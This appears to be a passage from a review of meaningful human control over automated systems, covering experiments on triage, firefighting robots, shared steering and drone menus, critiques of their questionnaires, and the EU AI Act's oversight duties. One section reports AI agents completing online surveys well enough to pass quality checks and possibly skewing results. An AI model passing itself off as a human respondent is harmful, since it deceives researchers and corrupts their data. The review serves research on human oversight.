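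By the same reasoning, greying out five manoeuvres that would crash the drone should preserve the operator's control, because she wants the drone to survive. But participants with one live button felt less autonomous than the others, even though their menu served that goal perfectly for nine rounds. The flight simulator's autopilot was also designed to prevent collisions, which participants wanted to avoid, and their sense of agency fell with every step it took over. Tiebosch maintains that such results are compatible with the theory. At the least, they show that a machine can serve someone's goal without making her feel in control.

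A sense of agency would not be a condition of control even if it matched tracking perfectly. The best argument for making it a condition comes from tracing, which already includes a state of mind, since someone has to appreciate that they are responsible for the system. A person who feels that the machine is doing everything may lose sight of that responsibility, and may then check less carefully or hesitate to step in. If so, a weak sense of agency would gradually undermine control.

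However, appreciating one's responsibility is different from feeling like the author of an event. A fleet manager can know that she will have to answer for tonight's flights even though she will be asleep during them and won't feel that she is causing anything. A sense of agency is also easy to produce without control, as placebo buttons and the hidden help in the joystick experiment show. Any rule that accepted the feeling as evidence of control would reward designers for using such tricks.

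Requiring operators to feel a sense of agency would cause problems. People who obey orders report feeling much less responsible. If feeling less responsible reduced the control that responsibility depends on, an organisation could shield its staff from blame by making their work feel mechanical. The sense of agency is also difficult to measure. It therefore makes more sense to require that operators know what they are responsible for, and to treat a weak sense of agency as a possible warning that they have stopped paying attention.

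### When reasons do not pick out one action

Tracking seems to rest on the assumption that weighing all the relevant reasons will determine what a system should do. Kozlovski objects that reasons often leave several options open. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal, as if a coin toss would settle the matter.

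The same can happen with a drone. Suppose it carries a painkiller, and one route would deliver it ten minutes sooner while the other passes over fewer houses. A reasonable person could choose either. Making the faster route another minute faster would probably not settle the choice, though it would if the two routes had been exactly equally good.

Kozlovski argues that existing versions of tracking don't solve this. Herman Veluwenkamp proposes that systems should respond only to good reasons, not to whatever motivates the user, but good reasons can support both routes. Restricting the system to situations that people have approved in advance doesn't help if the choice arises within those situations. Kozlovski also doesn't think that ranking reasons by their distance from the action removes the problem, since a faster delivery and a safer neighbourhood, for example, could both be distal aims.

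Philosophers also disagree about how a person should choose in such a case. Some attribute the difficulty to a vague standard of comparison and recommend settling on a more precise one. Ruth Chang thinks people can commit to one option, and that the commitment gives them a new reason to prefer it. In her view, people shape their own lives through these choices. Kozlovski does not offer a solution for machines.

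The objection makes the number of available actions matter in a way that tracking and tracing alone do not. When only one manoeuvre will save the drone, software that greys out the others removes nothing a sensible operator would want. When two routes are both reasonable and the software shows only one, it settles a choice that the reasons leave open. Explaining those reasons to the operator would not help much, because they support the hidden route equally well. Someone could still have made the choice legitimately, for instance if the company had openly decided to put speed first. Otherwise, the operator is approving a preference that came from a default setting and that no person held.

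### Is the concept too vague?

Legal scholars have criticised "meaningful human control" as vague, and the theory of tracking and tracing only partly resolves the problem. It does not specify whether a person needs an expert's knowledge of a system's inner workings or only needs to know how the system usually behaves. Kozlovski explains that this is deliberate, so that the theory can apply to anything from weapons to surgical robots. As a result, designers cannot learn directly from the theory whether two working buttons are enough.

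Governments similarly disagree about what their own wording means. In Geneva, Bangladesh and Israel discussed the same few paragraphs. Bangladesh warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural", while Israel held that it could consist of designing the weapon, planning the mission and activating it, without continuous supervision. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, whereas the ICRC considered all of them mandatory.

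Panama's delegate rejected the complaint, saying that human control is neither new nor vague after more than ten years of discussion. The law uses other open-ended standards, such as reasonable care, which courts make more precise case by case. The measures on the Geneva list are far more concrete than the phrase itself. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged governments to keep that level of detail, along with requirements for testing and predictability. It acknowledged during the talks, though, that the measures set no thresholds. For example, a commander has to limit the area in which a weapon operates, but the list gives no maximum size for that area.

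The vagueness of "meaningful human control" is a more serious problem for people certifying a system than for people judging an obvious failure. We don't need a precise threshold to see that the operator who didn't know about the camera's fault lacked meaningful control over a landing at dusk. Comparing two plausible interfaces is much harder and requires a way to rate how much control each leaves to people.

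## Triage, firefighting and driving experiments that rate human control

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have tried to rate human control. In three experiments, people shared decisions with a machine in a simulated emergency unit, a burning building or a car. The researchers then rated the participants' control using questionnaires, records of the participants' actions, or both.

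### Sixteen patients and nine beds

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, asked 21 people with no medical background to play a doctor during a pandemic. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession. The participant could send each one to intensive care (three beds), a ward (six beds) or home. A card showed how ill and how fit the patient was, and their age, gender, marital status and profession. Participants had to follow ethical guidelines, which did not settle every case.

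Participants did the first round alone. They then did three rounds with an AI, in random order, each with a different division of work:

- Advice: the AI showed statistics about other patients and recommended a place, and the participant decided about every patient.
- Divided patients: the participant and the AI each triaged some of the patients. The AI passed patients to the participant when it rated them about equally.
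- Advance instructions: the AI triaged everyone, using values the participant had stated beforehand.

With advance instructions, participants could influence who got a bed only before the first patient arrived, by saying which kinds of people should have priority. The AI then gave each patient 1 to 3 points for the severity of their symptoms and added or subtracted up to 1 point for fitness and personal characteristics. A total of 3 or more meant intensive care, 2 to 3 meant the ward, and less than 2 meant home, as long as beds were free. Suppose a participant had given priority to older people, women, married people and health workers, and two patients arrived with moderate symptoms and low fitness. A single male librarian of 28 would score 1.2 and go home, while a married female nurse of 62 would score 2.6 and get a ward bed.

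### Subjective, normative and moral control

Van den Bosch and colleagues divide meaningful human control into three components. Subjective control is how much people feel in control. Normative control is their ability to make the team follow rules set by an outside authority, such as medical guidelines. Moral control is their ability to make it act on their own moral values.

The researchers measured subjective control by asking participants to rate four statements after each round, and to say how content they were with four of the decisions. They measured normative control as the share of decisions that followed the guidelines, as judged by an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience. For moral control, they scored each decision +1 if it fitted the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores.

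| Design | Who decided | Decisions that followed the guidelines | Moral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | Participant | Fewest | −0.02 |
| Advice | Participant | More than alone | 0.12 |
| Divided patients | Both | Most | −0.22 |
| Advance instructions | AI | Not significantly different from alone | −0.14 |

Neither measure of subjective control differed significantly between the designs, although according to the abstract participants "were able to exercise more control" when they received advice or divided the patients. Other ratings did differ. With advance instructions, participants liked the task less, found it less believable and felt less burdened by moral choices. They may well have noticed that they were no longer deciding anything, but their control ratings didn't clearly reflect this. With 21 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The four statements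 were also about keeping an overview, time pressure and whether the decisions had been good, not about control over the AI, and participants could approve of decisions they hadn't influenced.

The guideline scores differed, but they more plausibly measured the quality of decisions than control. Participants working alone made every decision themselves but scored lowest. If following the guidelines showed control, people would have gained control by handing some of their patients to an AI. Practice may also have raised scores in the AI rounds, because the solo round always came first, but it can't explain the differences among the three AI designs.

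Van den Bosch and colleagues call guideline compliance a weak measure because a team can follow the rules by coincidence. A person in full control can also break a rule on purpose. Suppose a participant put a very ill but fit patient on the ward to keep the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker. The nurse had judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were free, so this decision could count as a violation even if it saved a life. The researchers believe many participants planned ahead this way, but their data can't confirm it.

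The moral scores were all close to zero and did not differ significantly. The researchers blame their abstract questions about values, such as whether age should matter when beds are scarce. This can't be the whole explanation, because with advance instructions the AI applied the participant's answers, and the researchers scored its decisions against those same answers. The decisions should have matched even if participants hadn't meant what they said, yet the average score was −0.14. A likelier reason is that the score ignored medical need. If a participant favoured married people, sending a married patient home counted as −1 even when the patient was barely ill.

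Having the final decision about every patient does not guarantee control either. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) tested the same designs with healthcare experts in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* and warned that advice can bias people without their knowing it. They also warned that people who divide patients with an AI may feel in control because they can change the division, but may not have time to do so accurately. Physicians in the *Do as AI say* experiments often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person. A doctor who receives advice has as many available actions as one working alone, but may use fewer of them.

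### A robot that decides who decides

In the firefighting experiment, the robot chose which decisions to leave to the human. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, had 72 people supervise two simulated robots, one after the other, as they searched a burning building for victims. Some decisions put lives at risk, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue someone. The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and handed it to the participant if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Participants could always take over a decision from the robot or hand one to it.

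The estimates came from formulas based on a survey of 54 people. For sending in a firefighter to rescue a victim, the formula was:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes the building can still withstand the fire − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold − 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire

Suppose the building can hold for 40 minutes, the temperature is too high and the victim is far from the source. The sensitivity is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. The less autonomous robot, with a threshold of 3.5, would leave this decision to the participant, while the more autonomous robot, with a threshold of 5.0, would decide for itself. In the survey, people on average became uncomfortable with a robot deciding once the sensitivity reached 4.2, so the researchers thought the participant should take this decision back from the more autonomous robot.

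The idea of counting such interventions appears in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024), a focus group study with five experts. The paper counts a hit when the person takes over a sensitive decision that the robot had wrongly kept, and a miss when the person doesn't. The focus group also concluded that good outcomes alone can't establish how much control someone had, because the reasons behind them matter too. The guideline scores in the triage experiment have the same limitation.

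### A control score based on the weakest part

For the 2025 experiment, Verhagen and colleagues combined five measures:

1. Self-rated control, from seven statements about matters such as time pressure, overview and discomfort.
2. Knowledge of the situation, from a quiz.
3. Knowledge of the robot and what it had found, from another quiz.
4. Appropriate interventions, from a record of which decisions participants took back or gave away.
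5. Awareness of moral responsibility, from ratings of how responsible the participant and the robot were for bad outcomes.

They converted each to a scale from 0 to 100% and used the lowest as the control score, so someone who scored 90, 80, 50, 70 and 80 would get 50. The reasoning is that a person lacks control if they understand the situation perfectly but never step in, or if they step in without understanding it, and an average would hide either problem.

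Participants scored 51% on average with the less autonomous robot and 47% with the more autonomous one, a small but significant difference. They also trusted the less autonomous robot more on moral qualities such as sincerity and integrity (5.8 vs. 5.4 out of 7), but not significantly more on competence. They overrode the less autonomous robot's division of decisions less often.

Part of the difference in control follows from how the researchers scored interventions. The less autonomous robot handed over every decision with a sensitivity above 3.5, so a participant who never changed who decided would get full marks for interventions. With the more autonomous robot, the same participant would lose marks for every missed decision with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0. Interventions were the weakest part in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot, but in only 1% with the other. One could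 defend this scoring because a good design shouldn't depend on people catching the machine's mistakes, but the score then reflects the design more than what the person does.

The quizzes also had a lot of influence. Knowledge of the robot was most often the weakest part, in 39% of cases. Some questions tested whether participants knew when the robot would hand over a decision, which matters for control, while others asked which victim it had found in a particular office. With eight questions per quiz in each task, one answer was worth 12.5 percentage points, more than three times the difference between the robots.

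The records of interventions are more informative than the combined score. Participants could take over any decision, but with the more autonomous robot they did so in only 27% of the cases where the researchers thought they should. Many may not have realised that they needed to. The less autonomous robot left 71% of decisions to people and the more autonomous one left 19%, yet only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the other and 5 had no preference. These results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that people prefer more involvement.

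### Explaining what could go wrong

Each participant received one of three kinds of explanation when the robot assigned a decision. All three gave the options and the estimated sensitivity. One gave nothing more, another also included how much each feature of the situation had added to the estimate, and the third also included the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

People who saw the consequences took more decisions back from the robot. With the more autonomous robot, they did so increasingly often once the sensitivity passed 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such rise. This is encouraging because they intervened more where it mattered most, without having more actions available than the other groups. In interviews, they also gave human control and responsibility as reasons for stepping in.

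Yet the explanation had no significant effect on the control score. Better interventions can't raise a participant's score if its weakest part is a quiz. Intervening may even have lowered some scores. The statements about control included "I felt uncomfortable during (some) decisions I made" and one about making decisions that participants would not want to make in real life. The triage experiment used almost the same statements to measure moral burden, not control. If discomfort counted as a lack of control in the firefighting score, as seems likely, participants could lose points for taking over a painful decision. Self-rated control was the weakest part of the score in 24% of cases among people who saw the consequences, compared with about 16% in the other groups.

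### Two ways to share a steering wheel

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers travel along a simulated two-lane road in virtual reality. The car kept to 50 km/h and partly steered itself. The drivers had a steering wheel but no pedals, and had to help the car overtake slower traffic. At some point in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

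The experiment compared two ways of sharing control of the steering wheel. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, and the driver can feel the automation's force. In traded control, only one steers at a time. The automation stops steering when the driver turns the wheel hard enough, and gradually takes over again after the driver has relaxed for more than a second. Each driver completed four drives with each system.

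After every drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on three of the four properties of meaningful human control that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed. Three of these covered mutual understanding and working together, one covered sufficient control and one covered feeling responsible. The researchers left out the fourth property, which concerns where the system may operate, because it was the same for both systems. The simulator recorded reaction times, the forces on the wheel and how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist.

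With shared control, drivers reacted faster, used less peak force and kept a larger safety margin. They also seemed to rate it higher for sufficient control, understanding the car and working together, but the researchers treat these differences as exploratory. Ratings of responsibility were high for both systems, unlike those from the drone operators who had one working button. But these drivers could always overrule the car, had to do so in every drive, and were told to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

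### Where feelings and behaviour matched

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between how people drove and how they rated the experience, but confirmed only one. The more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions. The evidence for this link is strong enough to remain statistically significant after a correction for testing 15 predictions.

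The car, however, followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance and did not adapt to individual drivers. When that path suited a driver, there was little conflict and the driver felt understood. The researchers conclude that designers could create this feeling by tuning the steering, without making the car any more responsive to the driver. A car could therefore score well on a questionnaire about mutual understanding without adapting to its driver.

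Drivers also felt more in control on drives where they reacted later, a significant link in the opposite direction from the prediction. Late reactions may need bigger corrections, which could make drivers more aware of their own influence. Alternatively, drivers who felt in control may have become complacent. George and colleagues doubt the complacency explanation because drivers felt more in control and reacted faster with shared control. But their analysis adjusted for which system drivers used, so comparing the two systems doesn't rule it out. Unlike the link with conflict, this one would not remain significant after correcting for 15 tests, and it may be a coincidence.

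The experiment found no significant link between how narrowly drivers avoided the motorcyclist and how much control they felt. The number of times they took over also did not predict how responsible they felt. With 24 drivers, the experiment could have missed weak links. Each rating also covered a whole drive, while the emergency was brief. Some drivers' comments suggest that particular moments mattered, such as when the car resisted a turn or returned to its lane too early.

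### Control or the impression of it

The experiments gave people different powers. In the triage task with advance instructions, participants could set priorities but couldn't change the decision about any patient. In the firefighting task, they could take over any decision, as long as they noticed that they should. In the driving task, they could correct the car at any moment but couldn't brake. A single questionnaire score for "control" doesn't capture these differences, because a person might reasonably give all three arrangements a 7 for different reasons.

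A high self-rating therefore doesn't show that someone had control. The triage ratings did not clearly fall when the AI made every decision, and drivers could feel understood by a car that did not respond to their intentions. George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control does not prove that a system meets the conditions for meaningful human control. Low ratings are still useful to designers. For example, a driver who complains that the steering wheel resists them has identified a real obstacle to taking over.

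Behaviour gives better evidence, especially when the machine is about to do something the person would want to stop. Every drive in the driving experiment included such a situation. The firefighting experiment included several with the more autonomous robot, which made decisions that most people would not want a robot to make. Neither the triage experiment nor the drone experiment tested whether participants would catch a bad recommendation.

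This kind of test works only if people can intervene, so it would automatically fail a system that people control by giving it instructions beforehand. Researchers could test such a system by having participants with opposite priorities instruct the triage software, then running the same patients through it. If their priorities change who gets a bed, the participants have real influence over the AI, though they still can't rescue a patient whose case they failed to foresee. Otherwise, the instructions are a pseudo-choice, however much control people feel while giving them.

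## What the questionnaires measure

The drone experiment's findings about autonomy, meaning and responsibility depend on how people rated a few short statements. Faas and colleagues published the full list, so readers can check what each answer could mean.

| Measure | Statements | Times asked |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | "I am so restricted by the available actions" that I can hardly decide for myself (reversed); "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently" | 4 |
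| Perceived meaningfulness | "The work I do is important"; "The work I do is meaningful" | 4 |
| Motivation | "I have fun performing the task" | 4 |
| Satisfaction | "I feel fulfilled performing the task" | 4 |
| Felt responsibility | "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" | 1 |

The researchers adapted these statements from other questionnaires. The autonomy statements, for example, come from a German survey of teachers and other education staff. Evidence that a full questionnaire works in a school doesn't necessarily apply to two of its statements used in a drone simulator.

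### A feeling or a description of the screen?

The experiment varied the number of available actions, and the first autonomy statement is about being restricted by "the available actions". An operator with one live button and five grey ones could agree with it just because that is what her screen shows. The statement therefore works partly as a check that participants noticed what the researchers changed (a manipulation check), and it reveals little about how the restriction felt.

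However, at least some participants with a single live button felt less restricted than their screen would suggest. If everyone in that group had merely described the menu, they would have agreed strongly with the first statement, scoring 1 after reversal, and even a 7 on the second would have given an average of only 4. The group's predicted average was 4.11.

The second statement has a different problem, which is that it mixes freedom with ability. A participant with six buttons who has just crashed three drones may disagree that she can "prevent crashes", even though nobody is restricting her. In self-determination theory, this is a lack of competence rather than autonomy.

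Both autonomy statements have a problem with construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it is supposed to capture. One is too close to a description of the interface, and the other is too close to a measure of performance. Faas and colleagues report only the average of the two, but they published their data, so other researchers could analyze each statement separately. If the groups differed only on the statement about restriction, the main result would show little more than that people had noticed the grey buttons.

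### Meaningful work and fun

"The work I do" is also ambiguous. Participants earned £6.32 for a session that typically lasted 40 minutes, and they could take "the work" to mean supervising delivery drones or helping with a scientific study. A participant with a single button might rate her work as less important because she doubts that the researchers can learn anything from her presses, a reason that an employee at a drone company would not have.

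Faas and colleagues describe motivation as what gives behaviour its direction, effort and persistence, but they measured it with a statement about fun. People can work hard at something they don't enjoy, so although the groups did not differ on this measure of motivation, they might still have differed in effort or persistence.

Answers about fun and fulfilment correlated at 0.87, which is a problem for discriminant validity, or how well measures of supposedly different concepts can be told apart. Random error in people's answers lowers correlations, and a standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If each statement had a reliability of 0.87, which would be high for a single statement, the corrected correlation would be 1. Faas and colleagues sensibly reported only the results for fun. The lack of an effect on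 motivation and on satisfaction should count as a single result.

### How consistent the answers were

Reliability is the extent to which scores reflect something consistent instead of random error. For a measure with several statements, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha. When the statements have similar spreads, it is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of statements and r is their average correlation. Two statements that correlate at 0.5 have an alpha of 0.67, and four such statements have an alpha of 0.80. Adding statements helps because their random errors partly cancel out. A single statement has no alpha at all.

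The drone papers report no alpha for autonomy or meaningfulness. But participants rated the same statements four times, so we can use the standard errors in the published model to estimate roughly how stable their answers were. Among people with the same menu, autonomy ratings in any one round had a variance of about 2.14, of which about 0.76 did not carry over from one round to the next. The correlation between two rounds was therefore about (2.14 − 0.76) / 2.14, or 0.64. The same calculation gives about 0.8 for meaningfulness and 0.7 for fun.

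These figures are good enough for comparing groups, and they show that people weren't answering at random. They don't establish that the statements are valid, since someone who agrees with almost everything will also answer consistently.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

When participants rate whether they were responsible for the crash, they might be thinking of causation, their role, or fault, and only fault is a matter of moral responsibility. A participant with six buttons who strongly agrees might mean that her press caused the crash, that the drone was in her charge, or that she should have chosen better. A participant with one button might disagree because her press made no difference, because her job was only to approve, or because she had done nothing wrong.

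In the 2024 paper, the statement is labelled "Personal Responsibility". In the 2026 paper on responsibility, Faas and colleagues label the same statement, answered by the same people, "Moral Responsibility". Relabelling the statement doesn't change what participants had in mind when they answered, so the conclusion that people felt *morally* responsible only when they had a choice goes beyond what they were asked.

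The questionnaire also included questions about how much participants were to blame and should be punished, which are closer to moral fault. Neither paper reports the answers. If blame ratings fell as sharply as responsibility ratings when only one action was available, the moral interpretation would be much more convincing.

The best clue so far comes from the three statements about having caused the crash or having been able to avoid or prevent it. The number of buttons accounted for 21% of the variation in the average of those answers, and 36% for the single statement about responsibility. Random error usually makes an effect look smaller, and it should affect one statement more than an average of three. The larger effect on responsibility therefore suggests that participants were thinking of more than causation, but they could have been thinking of their role as easily as their fault.

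Two other measures are hard to interpret. Participants rated whether "the system" was responsible, which could mean the autopilot that flew into trouble or the software that greyed out buttons. The software removed nothing for the group with six live buttons, so those participants may have been thinking of the autopilot. The measure of knowledge included the statement "I understand why the drone crashed", but participants had just read a message explaining the crash, so agreeing may only show that they had read it.

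### One score for freedom and responsibility

Vernhout and colleagues averaged the answers to three questions about freedom and control with the answer to one about responsibility, although the drone experiment kept these feelings separate. The answers correlated at between 0.61 and 0.94, and alpha was 0.93, which they treated as grounds for using a single score.

A high alpha shows that answers rose and fell together, which can happen even when they reflect different feelings. Suppose that each time an institution takes over a decision, people's sense of freedom drops by four points and their sense of responsibility by one. The two answers would correlate perfectly, but their average would drop by 2.5 points and hide the fact that the sense of freedom fell four times as much as the sense of responsibility.

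Very different people can also get the same combined score. Someone who answers 1 on freedom, control and autonomy (after reversal) but 7 on responsibility gets 2.5, and so does someone who answers 2, 2, 3 and 3. The first person feels she has no say but would still hold herself responsible for a failure, and a study of human oversight needs to identify people like her. The experiments therefore can't show whether responsibility fell as much as freedom when an institution took over.

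### Would a longer questionnaire help?

In *The Sense of Agency Scale*, Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) developed a questionnaire on people's general beliefs about being in control. They tested it on samples of 236 and 408 people, using factor analysis to look for groups of statements that people tend to answer in similar ways. They found two groups, one about having control and one about feeling helpless. They also compared the scale with measures of related ideas, such as belief in one's own abilities, to check that it measured something different. The drone statements have not gone through such tests in their new setting.

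But a French version of the scale worked poorly when Hurault, Broc and colleagues (2020) tested it on 517 people in *Measuring the Sense of Agency*. They dropped six of the 13 statements because they did not fit clearly into either group. The remaining statements had alphas of 0.64 for control and 0.55 for helplessness, below the usual minimum of 0.70, and the researchers called the construct validity "very poor". They suspected that some of the wording was ambiguous, since calling someone the "author" of an action, for example, can suggest a work of art or a crime.

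The scale would not solve the drone experiment's main problems either. Among the statements about control, Hurault and colleagues kept one about being completely responsible for the results of one's actions, so this scale also mixes control with responsibility. It is also meant to measure a lasting belief, and when 62 people answered it again after two months, their average score had hardly changed. It is therefore unlikely to detect the effect of a menu that someone has used for ten minutes. It would be more useful before the experiment, to find out whether people who usually feel in control mind restrictions more.

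The Sense of Agency Rating Scale is a better match because it is about a specific experience. Its developers designed it for studies of hypnosis, but *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues* includes a version for any task. One of its ten statements, "I chose how to respond", is about choice but not about the restriction. Other statements are about effortlessness, and a single live button could make a task feel effortless because there is nothing to decide. Researchers would need to analyse these statements separately from the rest.

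Need-satisfaction scales, based on self-determination theory, measure autonomy, competence and relatedness separately. *From AI use to positive functioning* (2026) took this approach in a survey of 379 employees who use AI at work. In the drone experiment, separate scores would help show whether people who had just saved a drone felt freer or only more capable, though they would not show what participants meant by "responsible".

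Questionnaires designed for people who work with decision support are still at an early stage. In *The Human in Command*, Yildiz (2021) developed one for staff at a consulting company and two hospitals, but too few people responded to confirm that the statements formed the intended groups. Its use of two ratings is worth copying. Staff rated both how far the software respected their autonomy and how important this was to them, which helps distinguish restrictions that people resent from those they notice but don't mind.

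### How large the effects are

The number of buttons accounted for 14% of the variation between participants in perceived autonomy, 6% in perceived meaningfulness and 36% in felt responsibility. These figures are slightly too high, because they would average about 1% even if the buttons had no effect. By a common rule of thumb, 6% is a medium effect and 14% a large one, so the effect on autonomy is right at the threshold for a large effect and the effect on responsibility is far above it.

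The effects on autonomy and responsibility are hard to compare exactly because participants rated responsibility once, just after a crash, while the autonomy figure is an average of four questionnaires. Random error could also have made the effect on autonomy look smaller than it was. But correcting for that error would raise the effect from 0.14 to the 0.36 found for responsibility only if the reliability of the autonomy scores were as low as 0.39 (0.14 / 0.36). The scores' stability of 0.64 between rounds makes that unlikely, so the number of buttons probably did affect responsibility more than autonomy.

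### Three papers, one experiment

*Give Me a Choice*, *Don't blame me* and *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* all report on the same 274 people, so their agreement is not evidence that the findings replicate. A review that counted them as three studies would give this sample three times its proper weight.

Participants answered questions about roughly twenty concepts, including stress, trust and tiredness. With that many measures, a few differences are likely to look significant by chance. A strict correction for twenty tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. The effects on autonomy, meaningfulness and felt responsibility are still significant at that threshold, but the effect on the system's responsibility, with a p-value of about 0.01, is not, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

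### Are two actions as good as six?

The drone experiment found no significant difference between two and six actions. Researchers can use an equivalence test to find out whether the two menus are equivalent for practical purposes. They first decide how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must fall entirely inside the chosen limits.

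Suppose that half a point of autonomy would matter. Averaged over the four questionnaires, people with six actions scored 0.19 points higher than people with two. The standard errors in the published model imply a standard error of about 0.21 for this difference, so the interval is

0.19 ± 1.645 × 0.21, or roughly −0.16 to 0.54

The upper end is just over half a point, so the two menus narrowly fail the test. A real gain of half a point from the extra four actions would be almost as large as the gain of about 0.6 from one action to two. The data are compatible with some choice being enough, but also with six actions being noticeably better than two.

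### Did autonomy improve decisions?

Among participants with a choice, each extra point of rated autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy. The researchers present this as support for the idea that autonomy contributes to performance. But success may have made participants feel more autonomous, since they rated their autonomy after learning whether the drone had survived. The second autonomy statement makes this especially likely, because someone who has just saved a drone has good reason to agree that she can prevent crashes. More skilled participants could also have both made better decisions and felt more confident.

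Faas and colleagues acknowledge that relations between motivation and performance are "likely reciprocal". They could use their existing data to examine the direction of influence by testing whether autonomy after round 5 predicts accuracy in rounds 6 to 9 among people who had performed equally well until then.

However, success can't explain why people with one action felt less autonomous. They saved nearly every drone in the first nine rounds. If success makes people feel autonomous, this should have raised their ratings, and the experiment may have underestimated how much the restriction reduced their sense of autonomy.

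### Guessing the purpose and imagining the job

Participants sometimes work out what a study is about and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who sees five grey buttons and then rates how restricted she is by the available actions can easily guess what the researchers are studying. The drone experiment limited this risk by showing each person only one type of menu, so participants could not deliberately rate one menu below another.

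The risk is greater in Vernhout and colleagues' experiments. In the first, each person rated 40 clearly labelled scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may have made participants focus on who decided what, but only to explain why reminders of future freedom had no effect.

Their participants also had to imagine the restrictions, and a better sample doesn't remove that limitation. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked a nationally representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults to evaluate descriptions of workplaces where human supervisors, an AI or both monitored safety. People expected the work to be less satisfying and less meaningful when an AI was involved. Because the descriptions were otherwise identical, the AI must have caused the difference in ratings. But the ratings reflect what people think such a job would be like. Workers might get used to the monitoring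 within a month, or come to hate it for reasons they hadn't foreseen.

### Answers written by AI

Faas and colleagues took participants' written explanations as a sign that they had stayed engaged. That inference is weaker now that participants can have a chatbot write for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, published in 2026, describes a pilot study on Prolific, the platform Faas and colleagues used. On a page with an open-ended question, 45% of participants copied or pasted text, or tried to. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as translating the question, so the 45% figure does not measure how many used AI.

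An AI agent can also complete a whole survey. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one whose answers were coherent enough to pass standard quality checks. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, the usual checks worked when the main concern was human error, but language models may get around them because they can reliably follow complex instructions.

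Researchers dispute how often this happens in real studies. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that can complete one survey has not shown that it can remain on a platform that tracks accounts, devices and behaviour over time. They also object that others can't test the claim because Westwood withheld the code. Their argument is reasonable, but one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They also distinguish agents that act alone from people who use AI to help with their answers. They consider such help a legitimate concern that researchers already know how to detect and reduce.

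For the drone experiment, the main worry is therefore that some people got help with their explanations. Faas and colleagues had posted their results by October 2024, before agents that could complete a web survey were widely available. A chatbot would also have been of little use for choosing a manoeuvre within seven seconds. Vernhout and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and 2022, so AI is unlikely to have affected their results much.

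If these experiments are repeated online today, AI agents answering the questionnaires are a bigger problem than careless people. Careless people add random noise, which tends to hide differences between groups. An AI agent shown one working button and asked how restricted it feels would probably answer that it is very restricted. Enough such answers could produce a clear effect of the expected kind even if nobody felt restricted.

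### A better study

A stronger experiment would bring participants into a laboratory, preferably including people who supervise machines for a living. They would rate their autonomy after choosing an action but before learning the result. Several statements would cover freedom to decide without mentioning the menu, and others would cover competence. After a crash, participants would answer separate questions about whether they caused it, whether preventing it was their job and whether they did anything wrong. A pilot study would check that participants distinguish between these ideas.

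Another group would only read a description of the interface and predict how they would feel using it. If their ratings matched those of people who had used it, the questionnaire might be measuring common beliefs about restriction rather than the experience of being restricted. To measure motivation, the researchers could offer extra flights at the end for little or no pay and count how many people continue.

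The experiment would also need more participants. If ratings varied as much as they did in the drone experiment, showing that two and six actions are equivalent to within half a point would take about 110 people per group. Narrowing the limit to 0.3 points would take about 300 per group. These figures assume the menus really are equally good and give the study an 80% chance of showing that they are.

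## The European duty of human oversight and who gets blamed

The European Union's AI Act covers what a human overseer must be able to do, not directly how she feels. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk systems, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

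### What an overseer must be able to do

Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
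- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so they depend on the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. Article 14 sets no minimum number of available actions and no minimum time for a decision.

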